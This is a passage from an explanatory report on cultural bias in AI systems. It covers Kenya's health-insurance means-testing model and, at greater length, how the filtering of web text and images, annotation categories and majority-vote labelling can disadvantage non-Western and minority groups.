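| 6,000 | 13,000 | 165.00 | 357.50 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550.00 | 550.00 |
| 34,000 | 27,000 | 935.00 | 742.50 |

Under the Kenyan rules, the first household would owe the 300-shilling minimum even with a perfect prediction, so the model's error accounts for 57.50 shillings of the overcharge and the minimum accounts for the rest. Because the Kenyan model predicts a logarithm, it pulls ratios, rather than amounts, towards the centre. With an R² of 0.46, a rural household that consumes a quarter of the typical amount would have an expected prediction of just over half the typical amount, and 2.75 percent of that prediction is more than double the correct charge.

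Moving all the predictions up or down only changes who bears the error. If developers added 7,000 shillings to every prediction in the table, the richest household's would be correct at 34,000, but the poorest's would rise to 20,000. If they subtracted 7,000, the poorest household's would be correct, but the richest's would fall to 20,000. Developers could also stretch the predictions away from the mean until they were right on average at every income. With an R² of 0.5, this would double the average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, because it would also magnify the model's mistakes about individual households. The original predictions therefore count as more accurate, even though they overcharge the poor.

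David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government knew it had to choose and prioritised assessing the wealthy correctly. His reason was that rich people who receive a low bill will never report the mistake, while poor people who receive a high one can appeal. The worry about the rich had some basis, since *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an earlier Kenyan programme of free insurance for vulnerable people, in which about 65 percent of beneficiaries came from the wealthiest fifths of the population.

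But the plan works only if people who have been overcharged appeal and win. They would first have to realise that the figure was wrong, although the government had published only a formula that few people could read. Then they would need the time and confidence to dispute an official's number. Someone with a salary may be able to find that time, but one participant in Maritim and colleagues' workshop said that for the poorest, a day without work means a day without food. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, did appeal, and the authority refused without giving a reason. Until the errors are corrected, a hospital may turn away an overcharged person who has not paid, whereas a rich person with a low bill loses nothing.

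### The authority's defence

The authority replied on 6 May 2026 in a statement quoted in People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). It said that it had consulted universities and outside experts, that it aimed to minimise both kinds of error, and that some of the questions the reporters had highlighted did not affect current premiums. Its main argument was that the old system had been worse, because someone earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5 percent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent.

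A percentage of income is fairer than that, provided the authority knows the income. On a true income of 10,000 shillings, the new charge would be the minimum of 300. If the model estimated that income at about 18,200, the charge would be 500 again. The error in Africa Uncensored's invented example is close to that size.

In *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, Bosire reports that the authority says it assessed 45 percent of informal households at 300 to 500 shillings a month, 47 percent at 501 to 850, and only 0.4 percent above 3,500. The authority took this as evidence that the model favours poor households. The figures show that very high bills are rare, but a model that overestimates low incomes and underestimates high ones would also produce them. To find out whether the charges are right, someone would have to compare them with what the households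 actually earn or consume. Grace says most of the people she registers are charged 650 shillings, which corresponds to an income of about 23,600. According to Africa Uncensored, 650 shillings is a tenth or more of some of these people's income, which would put their true income at 6,500 or less.

The authority also pointed out that other countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, use proxy means tests. Some studies have found that such tests identify poor households better than communities do. Lighthouse Reports also cites a review for the Australian aid agency, which found that the tests missed 44 to 71 percent of poor households in four countries. The investigation did not compare the Kenyan test with any alternative, so it does not show that another method would have done better.

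The authority acknowledged that no model is flawless. It promised quicker appeals and offered payment by instalments, and *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that it will keep refining the tool as it gathers more data. Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026) says the authority was still using the means test in November. By the end of March it had registered 12.6 million members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector, but only 4.78 million people were active contributors. At most 38 percent of the informal-sector members can have been paying, and if all the formal-sector members were paying, fewer than 5 percent of the informal-sector members were. Unaffordable charges are one likely reason so few paid, though people may also doubt that the scheme will pay their hospital.

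### What better accuracy could repair

Suppose the authority ran a new survey, found better questions and raised R² to 0.9. In the invented example, the household with a true income of 6,000 would then have an expected prediction of 7,400 and would pay the minimum. Recent data from enough poor households would also correct the errors that IDinsight traced to the old survey. Better evidence could correct some false beliefs about wealth too. Owning a house added more than anything else to Kamau and Wanjiku's predicted income, but a family that can never sell its house, because it stands on a grandparent's land, cannot use it to pay a premium. Asking whether a family could sell its house might distinguish these families from those that could.

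All these improvements would make the model better at predicting consumption. Maritim and colleagues heard a different objection when they interviewed 23 people involved in an earlier Kenyan insurance programme for the poor and held a workshop with 57. "Poverty at the local level is social, it is not mathematical," one county official said. Others agreed that standard indicators miss what a community means by poverty. For example, two widows in one village might eat equally little and own the same few things, but one has three sons in town who would pay for an operation and the other has nobody. Their neighbours may call only the second widow poor, while a model that predicted consumption perfectly would put both at the same level.

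The unit of measurement raises the same difficulty. The authority assesses households, and the model predicts consumption per person. If relatives in three homes share food and money, they could count as one household or three, and each person's apparent consumption would change accordingly. Developers can't settle this by reducing the model's error, because they need to know who belongs to a household before they can calculate the true figure.

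Greater accuracy would also not help people who never complete the form. A workshop participant said that most of the poorest people have no phone, so the authority "will not catch them". Others may not complete it because they would be ashamed to have officials class them as poor.

The evidence for this cultural fault is thinner than for the statistical one. Maritim and colleagues spoke mainly to officials, aid organisations and health workers, and they did not count the households that neighbours would call poor but the test would not. Local judgement had also caused problems in the earlier programme, when counties chose the beneficiaries. The same person could qualify in one county but not in another, local politicians influenced the lists, and some staff registered people in markets instead of visiting homes. Officials wanted a standard test partly for these reasons. Maritim and colleagues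 recommend combining such a test with community checks, and the authority would then have to decide which result to follow when the two differ.

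## Collecting and filtering training data

The Kenyan model learned from a survey of households that somebody had chosen, but nobody samples the world's people to train a large language or image model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, such a model learns from billions of texts or captioned pictures that developers have copied from the web. Before training, developers discard much of what they copied, using filters for language, offensive content and "quality". Each filter applies somebody's view of what good data looks like, and that view can be a cultural assumption.

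### From web pages to a training set

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English dataset that other researchers had made from the April 2019 snapshot and used to train language models. Its makers kept a page only if software rated it at least 99 percent likely to be English. They dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Of about 1.1 billion English pages, 365 million remained.

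These rules remove menus and placeholder text, but they also favour ordinary prose. A poem would lose any line that ends without punctuation. The word list was originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. Using software that guesses a writer's dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups with mostly sexual content. Others were about medicine, science or law. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using a list that schools normally use to control internet access to filter adult sites in another dataset, OSCAR.

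Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 came from steps before the word list was applied, or from software that failed to recognise the dialect. On the same estimates, dropping the list would have raised the dialect's share of documents only from 0.07 percent to about 0.11 percent. Just over half of C4's pages came from servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03 percent as many pages as the United States, although some Nigerian sites probably use foreign servers.

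### What counts as good text

A quality filter is often a classifier. For GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, OpenAI trained one to distinguish trusted sources from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit as the trusted sources. Their version was 91.7 percent accurate. But "high quality" meant only that a text came from one of those sources, so the accuracy score did not measure whether the text was good.

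They then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values, for example, was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, and it rated prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

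More recent filters have similar problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list from C4 flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The filters also disagreed. The word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4 percent. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, but they judged only 500 sentences, which the researchers had chosen to include many disputed cases.

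*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that losing this text may make models worse at understanding and writing minority dialects. But none of these audits compared a model trained with a filter to one trained without it. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) did train models in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about five million web documents into English, scored the translations with existing English filters, and taught a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They kept the top tenth of the documents in each language so that English would not displace the others. They report no harm on tests of regional and cultural knowledge, but their comparison datasets had also been filtered, so the result does not show that filtering is harmless.

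### Where the pictures come from

Image datasets have a similar geographic imbalance. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated the origins of pictures in two widely used collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Of the pictures they could place, about 45 percent in ImageNet and 32 percent in Open Images came from the United States. China supplied about 1 percent of each and India about 2 percent. The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad, in India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms "chain mail". (ImageNet's categories, especially those for people, contain assumptions of their own.)

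ImageNet is still a standard test of image models, and its pictures are mostly Western. A developer can therefore train models on pictures from much of the world but choose between them by their scores on mostly Western pictures.

### The "No Filter" experiment

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured what happens when developers keep only pictures with English captions, which was then common practice. They used a type of model called SigLIP, which converts every picture and every caption into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together, and different when they do not. The experiment had four steps:

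1. The researchers took a large collection of captioned pictures from the public web and removed sensitive and personal material.
2. They made three training sets. The English-only set contained the pictures with English captions. The global set contained all the pictures with their original captions. The translated global set contained the same pictures as the global set, with every caption machine-translated into English where necessary.
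3. They trained three models on each set, giving every model 10 billion picture-caption pairs so that all of them used the same amount of computing.
4. They tested the models by offering category names as captions and recording which one each model matched to a picture.

The translated set was meant to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the language. The category names were in English, so a model trained on many languages might have failed because it lacked practice in English. The table gives average scores in percent.

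| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding the caption for an everyday photograph) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street (household objects in 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |

The English-only models did better on the two standard tests but worse on the two worldwide ones. One labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. On household objects, training on translated global data improved accuracy slightly overall and more in poorer homes. The English-only models correctly classified 29.9 percent of pictures from homes with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4 percent of those from homes with at least $1,998. Translated global data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, but accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe.

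A team that looked only at ImageNet would choose the English-only model, because it scores 2.2 points higher. Its lead on COCO is even larger. Both tests consist mostly of Western pictures, so they barely reflect what the English filter removes. Adding a multilingual test would not necessarily help. The researchers also tried Crossmodal-3600, which has pictures from 36 language regions with captions by native speakers, but the three kinds of model did not differ significantly when the captions were in English or translated into it. Tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

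Without translation, the global data hardly improved the score for household objects, but it did make the models' representations of pictures more useful for identifying where a picture came from. In a separate test without captions, the researchers used these representations to guess each picture's country after 25 examples per country. On a set of everyday objects, the guesses were right 37.1 percent of the time with the global models and 23.2 percent with the English-only models.

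### A hundred billion examples

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion picture-caption pairs, ten times as many as the largest previously reported dataset. They compared models trained for one pass over all 100 billion pairs with models trained for ten passes over a random 10 billion, so both used the same amount of computing.

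For the largest model, the extra data raised the ImageNet score by only 0.7 points and slightly lowered the COCO caption score. The improvement was significant across the culturally diverse tests but not across the standard ones. Most of the benefit was in identifying where a picture came from. Accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street picture rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.3 for recognizing landmarks and 1.2 for recognizing household objects. A medium-sized model became slightly worse at recognizing household objects.

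The same study tested quality filters on datasets of 5 billion pairs. One filter used CLIP, an earlier model of the same general kind, to keep the English pairs whose picture and caption matched best. Compared with a random English sample, it raised the average score on Western tests from 76.8 to 77.9 but lowered the average on culturally diverse tests from 50.5 to 45.0. A second filter, trained on the researchers' own web data, lowered the culturally diverse average to 38.2. It cut landmark recognition from 55.8 to 29.8 percent but improved recognition of household objects on Dollar Street by more than 2 points, so a team that used no other cultural test would have seen only an improvement.

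A matching filter can favor English without any rule about language. If the scoring model was trained on few images of a *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house, it may give a low score to a picture of one with a correct caption. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* that English pairs made up about a third of a raw web collection but most of the highest-scoring pairs. When they translated all the captions into English before scoring, most of the highest-scoring pairs were ones originally in other languages.

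### Whether more global data solves the problem

The best evidence for filtering less narrowly comes from Nguyen and colleagues. Their models scored 28.3 percent on ImageNet after training on filtered English-only pairs and 32.9 percent after training on filtered translated pairs, so wider data improved the score even on a Western test. The size of the collection may explain why this differs from the "No Filter" result. Nguyen and colleagues began with 128 million pairs, and their English-only set had just 16 million, which the model went through about eight times. A developer with billions of English pairs has less to gain on an English test from more varied data.

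Pouget and colleagues propose a compromise for such developers: pretrain on translated global data, then fine-tune (train for a shorter time) on English-only data. In a comparison of different proportions, these models scored 70.3 to 70.9 percent on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only models. On landmarks they scored 44.3 to 45.9 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for English-only data and 49.5 percent for translated global data alone, so they kept less than half of the gain. Mixing five parts English-only data with one part translated global data throughout training did slightly better on landmarks, at 46.4 percent, with an ImageNet score of 70.3 percent. But this requires training a new model from the start, which costs more than 12 times as much as a short fine-tuning.

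Collecting more data also does little for people who are nearly absent from the web. Māori made up about 0.001 percent of the data that Wang and colleagues collected, and even with 100 billion pairs, their largest model failed to find the right Māori caption for a picture about 99 percent of the time. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs narrowed the same model's gap between the poorest and richest homes only from 33.0 points to 32.1.

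Giving rare languages more weight worked better than collecting more data in every language. When the researchers repeated Swahili pairs until they made up 1 percent of the training examples, a medium-sized model with 1 billion distinct pairs, about 460,000 of them in Swahili, found the right Swahili caption 24.9 percent of the time. Without reweighting, the same model with 100 billion pairs, about 46 million of them in Swahili, found it 20.5 percent of the time. Reweighting helped much less with Māori, probably because there were so few examples to repeat.

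### Consent and ownership

Collecting data more widely means taking more from people whom developers have so far left out, usually without asking them. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek consent from the students whose articles they copied, many of whom were minors. They trained no models on the articles and published only scores and demographic data for each school, whereas developers of commercial models want the material itself. Dodge and colleagues say that C4 probably contains personal information and copyrighted text, but they left measuring or removing it to others.

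Wang and colleagues used software to remove personal information and took their pairs only from public web pages. They withheld the data, the files describing it and their code, citing industry policy on proprietary assets, and suggested that other researchers rebuild the dataset from the web. People therefore have no direct way to find out whether their pictures are in the dataset. Publishing it would let them check, just as anyone can search the public copy of C4 for a website. But it would also give strangers another copy of whatever people had posted for their friends.

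Getting permission from individuals would not settle every case. Suppose a visitor photographs a funeral in a village and posts the picture under a licence that allows anyone to use it. The visitor owns the copyright, but the mourners never agreed to appear in a training set, and the village may regard the ceremony as closed to outsiders. Removing names and blurring faces would protect the mourners' privacy but would not address the village's objection. Some villagers might still want image software to recognise their ceremonies, and it may be unclear who can decide for all of them.

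Developers could instead collect pictures and captions by agreement with the people concerned. They could not reach 100 billion pairs that way, but the Swahili result suggests that they may not need to. Getting permission for several hundred thousand pairs would be slow and expensive, though far more practical than getting it for the whole web.

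## Categories, labels and the people who apply them

After developers collect messages or pictures, annotators label them. The developers draw up a list of categories, write instructions for applying them, and choose a rule for combining several annotators' opinions into one label. The dataset then records a single answer even where the annotators disagreed.

### The list of categories

ImageNet, the picture collection used to train the classifier that mistook Indian bridegrooms for chain mail, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. ImageNet's builders wanted pictures for a huge number of nouns, including nouns for people. *Excavating AI*, by Crawford and Paglen, reports 2,833 subcategories under "person". Some are occupations, such as "hairdresser", but others are racial groups or moral judgments, such as "bad person",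 "hypocrite" and "loser". A child in sunglasses appears under "failure", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane appears under "snob".

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that the builders searched the web for each noun, then showed online workers the noun, its definition and the pictures the search returned. The workers clicked on every picture that fitted, so nobody chose "failure" for the child from all the words that might apply. When asked whether a word fits a picture, people tend to say yes, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, although the word applies equally to Bahamians in T-shirts.

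Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed the person categories. Twelve graduate students in their department, from four countries, marked 1,593 of them as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, and only 158 averaged at least 4 out of 5. The team planned to remove the 1,593 categories, along with their roughly 600,000 pictures, and advised developers not to train models on the categories that scored below 4. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal but questioned how far it would solve the deeper problems.

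The ratings also reflected assumptions. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, though nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Bridegroom" also scored 5, presumably because every worker could easily picture one, but workers from different places would not all have pictured the same clothes. Yang and colleagues wondered whether to keep "bridegroom", one of only three person categories among the thousand in the standard ImageNet test.

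Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the person categories. It was 89 percent accurate on "ancient", a category for people who lived in ancient times, but many of the pictures in it showed ancient objects, which are easy to tell from people.

A racial category that is familiar in one society may be of little use in another. Communications of the ACM's *Confusing the Map for the Territory* quotes the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who was Igbo and Roman Catholic in Nigeria and had no need to think of herself as Black until she crossed the Atlantic. An annotator who labelled her photograph "Black" would apply an American category correctly but leave out how her neighbours in Nigeria identified her. Yang and colleagues' review of ImageNet also used American categories, measuring the variety of the pictures by characteristics taken from United States anti-discrimination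 law, with skin colour in place of race. That suits a study of American discrimination, but skin tone is not a relevant social marker in many parts of the world.

Lists of emotions raise a similar problem. Crawford and Paglen describe JAFFE, a widely used set of photographs in which ten Japanese women make seven expressions: happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and neutral. Using this list means assuming that these are the emotions that matter and that each has a fixed look. A labeller would have to put an embarrassed smile under "happiness" or "neutral". The women also posed the expressions in a laboratory, so even a system that reproduced every label would have been shown to be accurate only for posed expressions.

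### The written instructions

Recruiting annotators from many countries does not guarantee many points of view. According to *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most annotators on labelling platforms live in the Global South, but their instructions often contain the social categories of the Western organisations that commission the work. Annotators seldom have a way to question these categories. An annotator in Nairobi may therefore apply a Californian definition of "offensive" without sharing it. The paper is mainly theoretical and does not measure how often such a mismatch changes a label.

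Some researchers adapt their instructions to the annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments sexist or not sexist. The guidelines gave different examples for each dialect but used the same definition. A comment was sexist if it demeaned women, discriminated against them, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harm to them. This included "benevolent sexism", meaning flattering or protective remarks that hold women to a traditional role. Counting such remarks as sexist is itself a cultural judgement, since a reader who thinks that role honourable might disagree.

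Annotators and models can share a definition and still judge the same comment differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their definition of sexism to GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model. They examined 89 comments that it labelled sexist but that the majority of annotators and two smaller Arabic models did not. Of these comments, 35 gave women religious or modesty advice, such as that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. The definition does not make clear whether such advice "reinforces stereotypes". The researchers could not tell whether the model was biased against religious content or applied a different view of gender norms.

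Instructions also determine what annotators know about a message. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic bias against African American English in all five. Other classifiers of the time were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, even though the wording was the same.

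### From several opinions to one label

Developers usually ask several people to label each message and then keep the most common answer. Suppose three annotators from one community say a message is inoffensive, and two from another say it is offensive. The majority label is "inoffensive". A model that gives this answer is marked correct on the test set, even though both annotators from the second community found the message offensive.

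Now suppose the same five people label 200 messages and split in this way on 20 of them.

| Messages | First community (3 annotators) | Second community (2 annotators) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Inoffensive | Inoffensive | Inoffensive |
| 40 | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 20 | Inoffensive | Offensive | Inoffensive |

A model that reproduces every majority label scores 100 percent on the official test. Its accuracy against the second community's labels is 90 percent, which still sounds good. But the 20 errors are exactly the messages on which the two communities differ. The second community finds them offensive and the model lets them through, so the false negative rate is 20 of 60, or 33 percent. A model that also flagged those 20 messages would match the second community's labels perfectly but score only 90 percent on the official test, so developers who went by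 accuracy would reject it.

Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would not help, because 300 votes to 200 gives the same result as three to two. If the developers had recruited two people from the first community and three from the second, all 20 labels would have flipped, and a different model would have scored 100 percent.

Majority voting nonetheless corrects careless errors very well. If five annotators share a standard and each independently mislabels one message in ten by mistake, their majority will be wrong on less than 1 percent of messages. The value of voting therefore depends heavily on how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness.

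### Carelessness or a different judgement

Labelling is repetitive and often badly paid, and anyone who labels hundreds of messages will misread a few. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, which come from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or technical faults, from disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences between people. It cites research on two datasets of the kind that developers use to train chatbots. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. That is still a lot of errors, and the share will vary by task, so developers need to check their own annotators.

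Bazaid and Zubiaga checked the annotators' reliability in two ways. They hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and every annotator got at least 95.3 percent of them right. They also repeated 96 comments in later batches, and annotators gave the same answer 93.4 percent of the time on average. Yet the three annotators for each dialect disagreed on 34.1 percent of comments.

If the changed answers were random slips, each annotator slipped on roughly 3.4 percent of comments, since a slip on either occasion produces a mismatch. Three such annotators who otherwise agreed would split on about 10 percent of comments, so carelessness would explain roughly a third of the splits at most. The true share could be higher, because people may slip more often on difficult comments, and the hidden ones were all easy.

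*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for careless annotation in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that justified their choice. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6 percent) divided annotators over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. If the disputes had been spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, about a third would have been of this kind.

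Pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was offensive or hateful shared, on average, 59 percent of the words that either had highlighted, compared with 57 percent for pairs who agreed. Some chose exactly the same words and still gave different labels. This counts against misreading as the cause of the disagreements, because if one annotator had misread the post, the two should have highlighted different words. It does not show that the annotators had different values, though, because the instructions may not have made clear where offence becomes hatred. HateXplain also has no information about who the annotators were, so nobody can tell whether their standards were cultural or personal.

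*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider errors between neighbouring categories less harmful than other errors. That is reasonable for a film rating. But if a platform deletes hate speech and leaves offensive posts up, a disagreement over which of those labels applies is also a disagreement over whether to delete the post.

The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or removing annotators who do not follow instructions, and rewriting ambiguous instructions. For disagreements that come from values or beliefs, it also suggests improving the instructions or the categories. Such changes can make the labels agree without changing anyone's opinion. If the instructions said to call a message offensive only when it contains a slur, the two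 communities in the example might label all 200 messages the same way, but the second community would still be offended by the same 20 messages. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether labels behave as if there were one shared answer, to help developers decide whether to merge them at all.

### How much culture explains

Annotators can sincerely disagree for reasons unrelated to culture. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure culture's role. In it, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabelled 600 examples from existing datasets, giving 16,299 labels in total. For a dataset about the acceptability of everyday behaviour, the original labels had a correlation of 0.76 with the average answers of people from English-speaking countries and 0.45 with those of Latin Americans, where 1 would be a perfect match.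 But the correlation for a group of "Confucian" countries was 0.75, so the labels did not simply fit Western countries best. Latin America also supplied only 281 labels, compared with 8,289 from the English-speaking countries. Averages of fewer answers are less stable, which lowers a correlation even if the groups hold the same values.

For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets that would allow a better test. The datasets had to include ratings of whether content was safe, offensive or harmful, and both demographic and geographic information about the raters. Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records qualified. The researchers then assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map by country.

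Comparing the average rating in each zone could mislead, because one zone's raters might be younger, include a few very strict people, or have seen worse messages. A multilevel model estimates such influences together. For ratings on a scale, its basic form is

*H*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *c*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *H*ᵢⱼ is the rating that rater *i* gives to item *j*, and *β*₀ is a baseline. The effect of the rater's cultural zone is *c*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ is how strict that rater is compared with others, *v*ⱼ is how harmful raters in general find the item, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Saakyan and colleagues first fitted a model with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity in place of the zone. When they then added the zone, the fit improved by more than chance would explain in six of the eight datasets.

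Averaged over all eight datasets, adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only 4.6 percent. Together, the zone and the demographic categories still leave most of the differences in raters' strictness unexplained.

A small average effect can still change the label on particular items. The researchers divided countries into the map's four quadrants and looked for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. These made up 11 to 14 percent of items in the four datasets with the most usable items. One was a comment that began "Disgusting!" and told the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. Among raters from countries with high self-expression values, all 5 from traditional countries called it harmful, but none of the 8 from secular countries did. If developers recruited nobody from the quadrant that objected, they would label about a tenth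 of all items safe even though most people in that quadrant would probably call them unsafe.

The estimate of a tenth depends on the cut-off. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if they estimated at least a 50 percent chance that only one quadrant would object. With three raters in each of two quadrants, two objections from one quadrant and none from the other would be enough. With a cut-off of 70 percent, the share fell to about 3 percent. The count also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a system removes something that only one quadrant considers harmless.

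Recruiting raters from every quadrant is expensive, so the researchers tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two models on the human ratings and prompted two others to answer as people from each quadrant would. On the only dataset tested that had ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that calls everything unsafe. All four models were small, so larger ones may do better. The models were somewhat more useful for choosing which items to send to people. One trained model scored 0.72 at separating culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe, on a measure where flagging everything would score about 0.67.

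### Disagreement within a community

The five-annotator example is too simple, because members of a community rarely all agree. One of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan annotators labelled 33 percent of the comments sexist, and another labelled 55 percent. Recruitment rules can also hide differences. In an early pilot, the researchers accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. They then required each annotator's nationality, country of birth and current residence to match. This excludes people who barely know the culture, but also a Moroccan who was born in Marseille and moved to Rabat at age five.

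Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Twenty-one annotators from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities labelled 300 posts containing slurs against their own groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. One annotator took a post about "a lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

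The researchers recruited a small sample through groups for people who work in AI and gave the annotators no training, so some of the disagreement may come from difficult questions. Even so, the results cast doubt on the common practice of hiring a few members of an affected group and treating their majority view as the group's opinion.

The annotators' answers also depended on who they imagined had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, an automated moderation tool that scores only the text. For the slur against Black people, the tool in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report a post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

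### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Developers can train a model on more than the majority label. These are the main options for the message on which the five annotators split three to two.

| Method | What the model learns from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Inoffensive" | The two dissenting answers |
| Soft label | 60 percent inoffensive, 40 percent offensive | Which people dissented |
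| Per-annotator model | Each annotator's own answer | Anyone who was not an annotator |

Muhumuza and colleagues trained the same language model on HateXplain in each of these ways. Overall accuracy was about 69 percent every time. On posts where the annotators had agreed, accuracy was 83 percent with the per-annotator model and 80 percent with either majority or soft labels. On disputed posts, it was 55 percent with the per-annotator model and 58 percent with either kind of label. Neither soft labels nor the per-annotator model significantly improved accuracy at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts.

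The test put the alternatives at a disadvantage, though, because representing two opinions doesn't raise a model's accuracy score. The researchers also averaged the per-annotator model's 106 separate predictions into one answer, which partly restores the vote that the method was meant to avoid. But when the per-annotator model was wrong about a boundary post, its average confidence was 50 percent, compared with 71 percent for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could use low confidence to decide which posts to send to a person.

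Bazaid and Zubiaga's results make that look less promising. Soft labels usually moved their models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, as if the models had become less certain about everything. No method reliably identified the comments that people would dispute. Similar scores can also hide opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and a smaller Arabic model 0.77 on a measure that gives equal weight to sexist and non-sexist comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra erred mostly by flagging comments that the annotators had accepted, while the smaller model often missed remarks that prescribed women's roles without insulting anyone.

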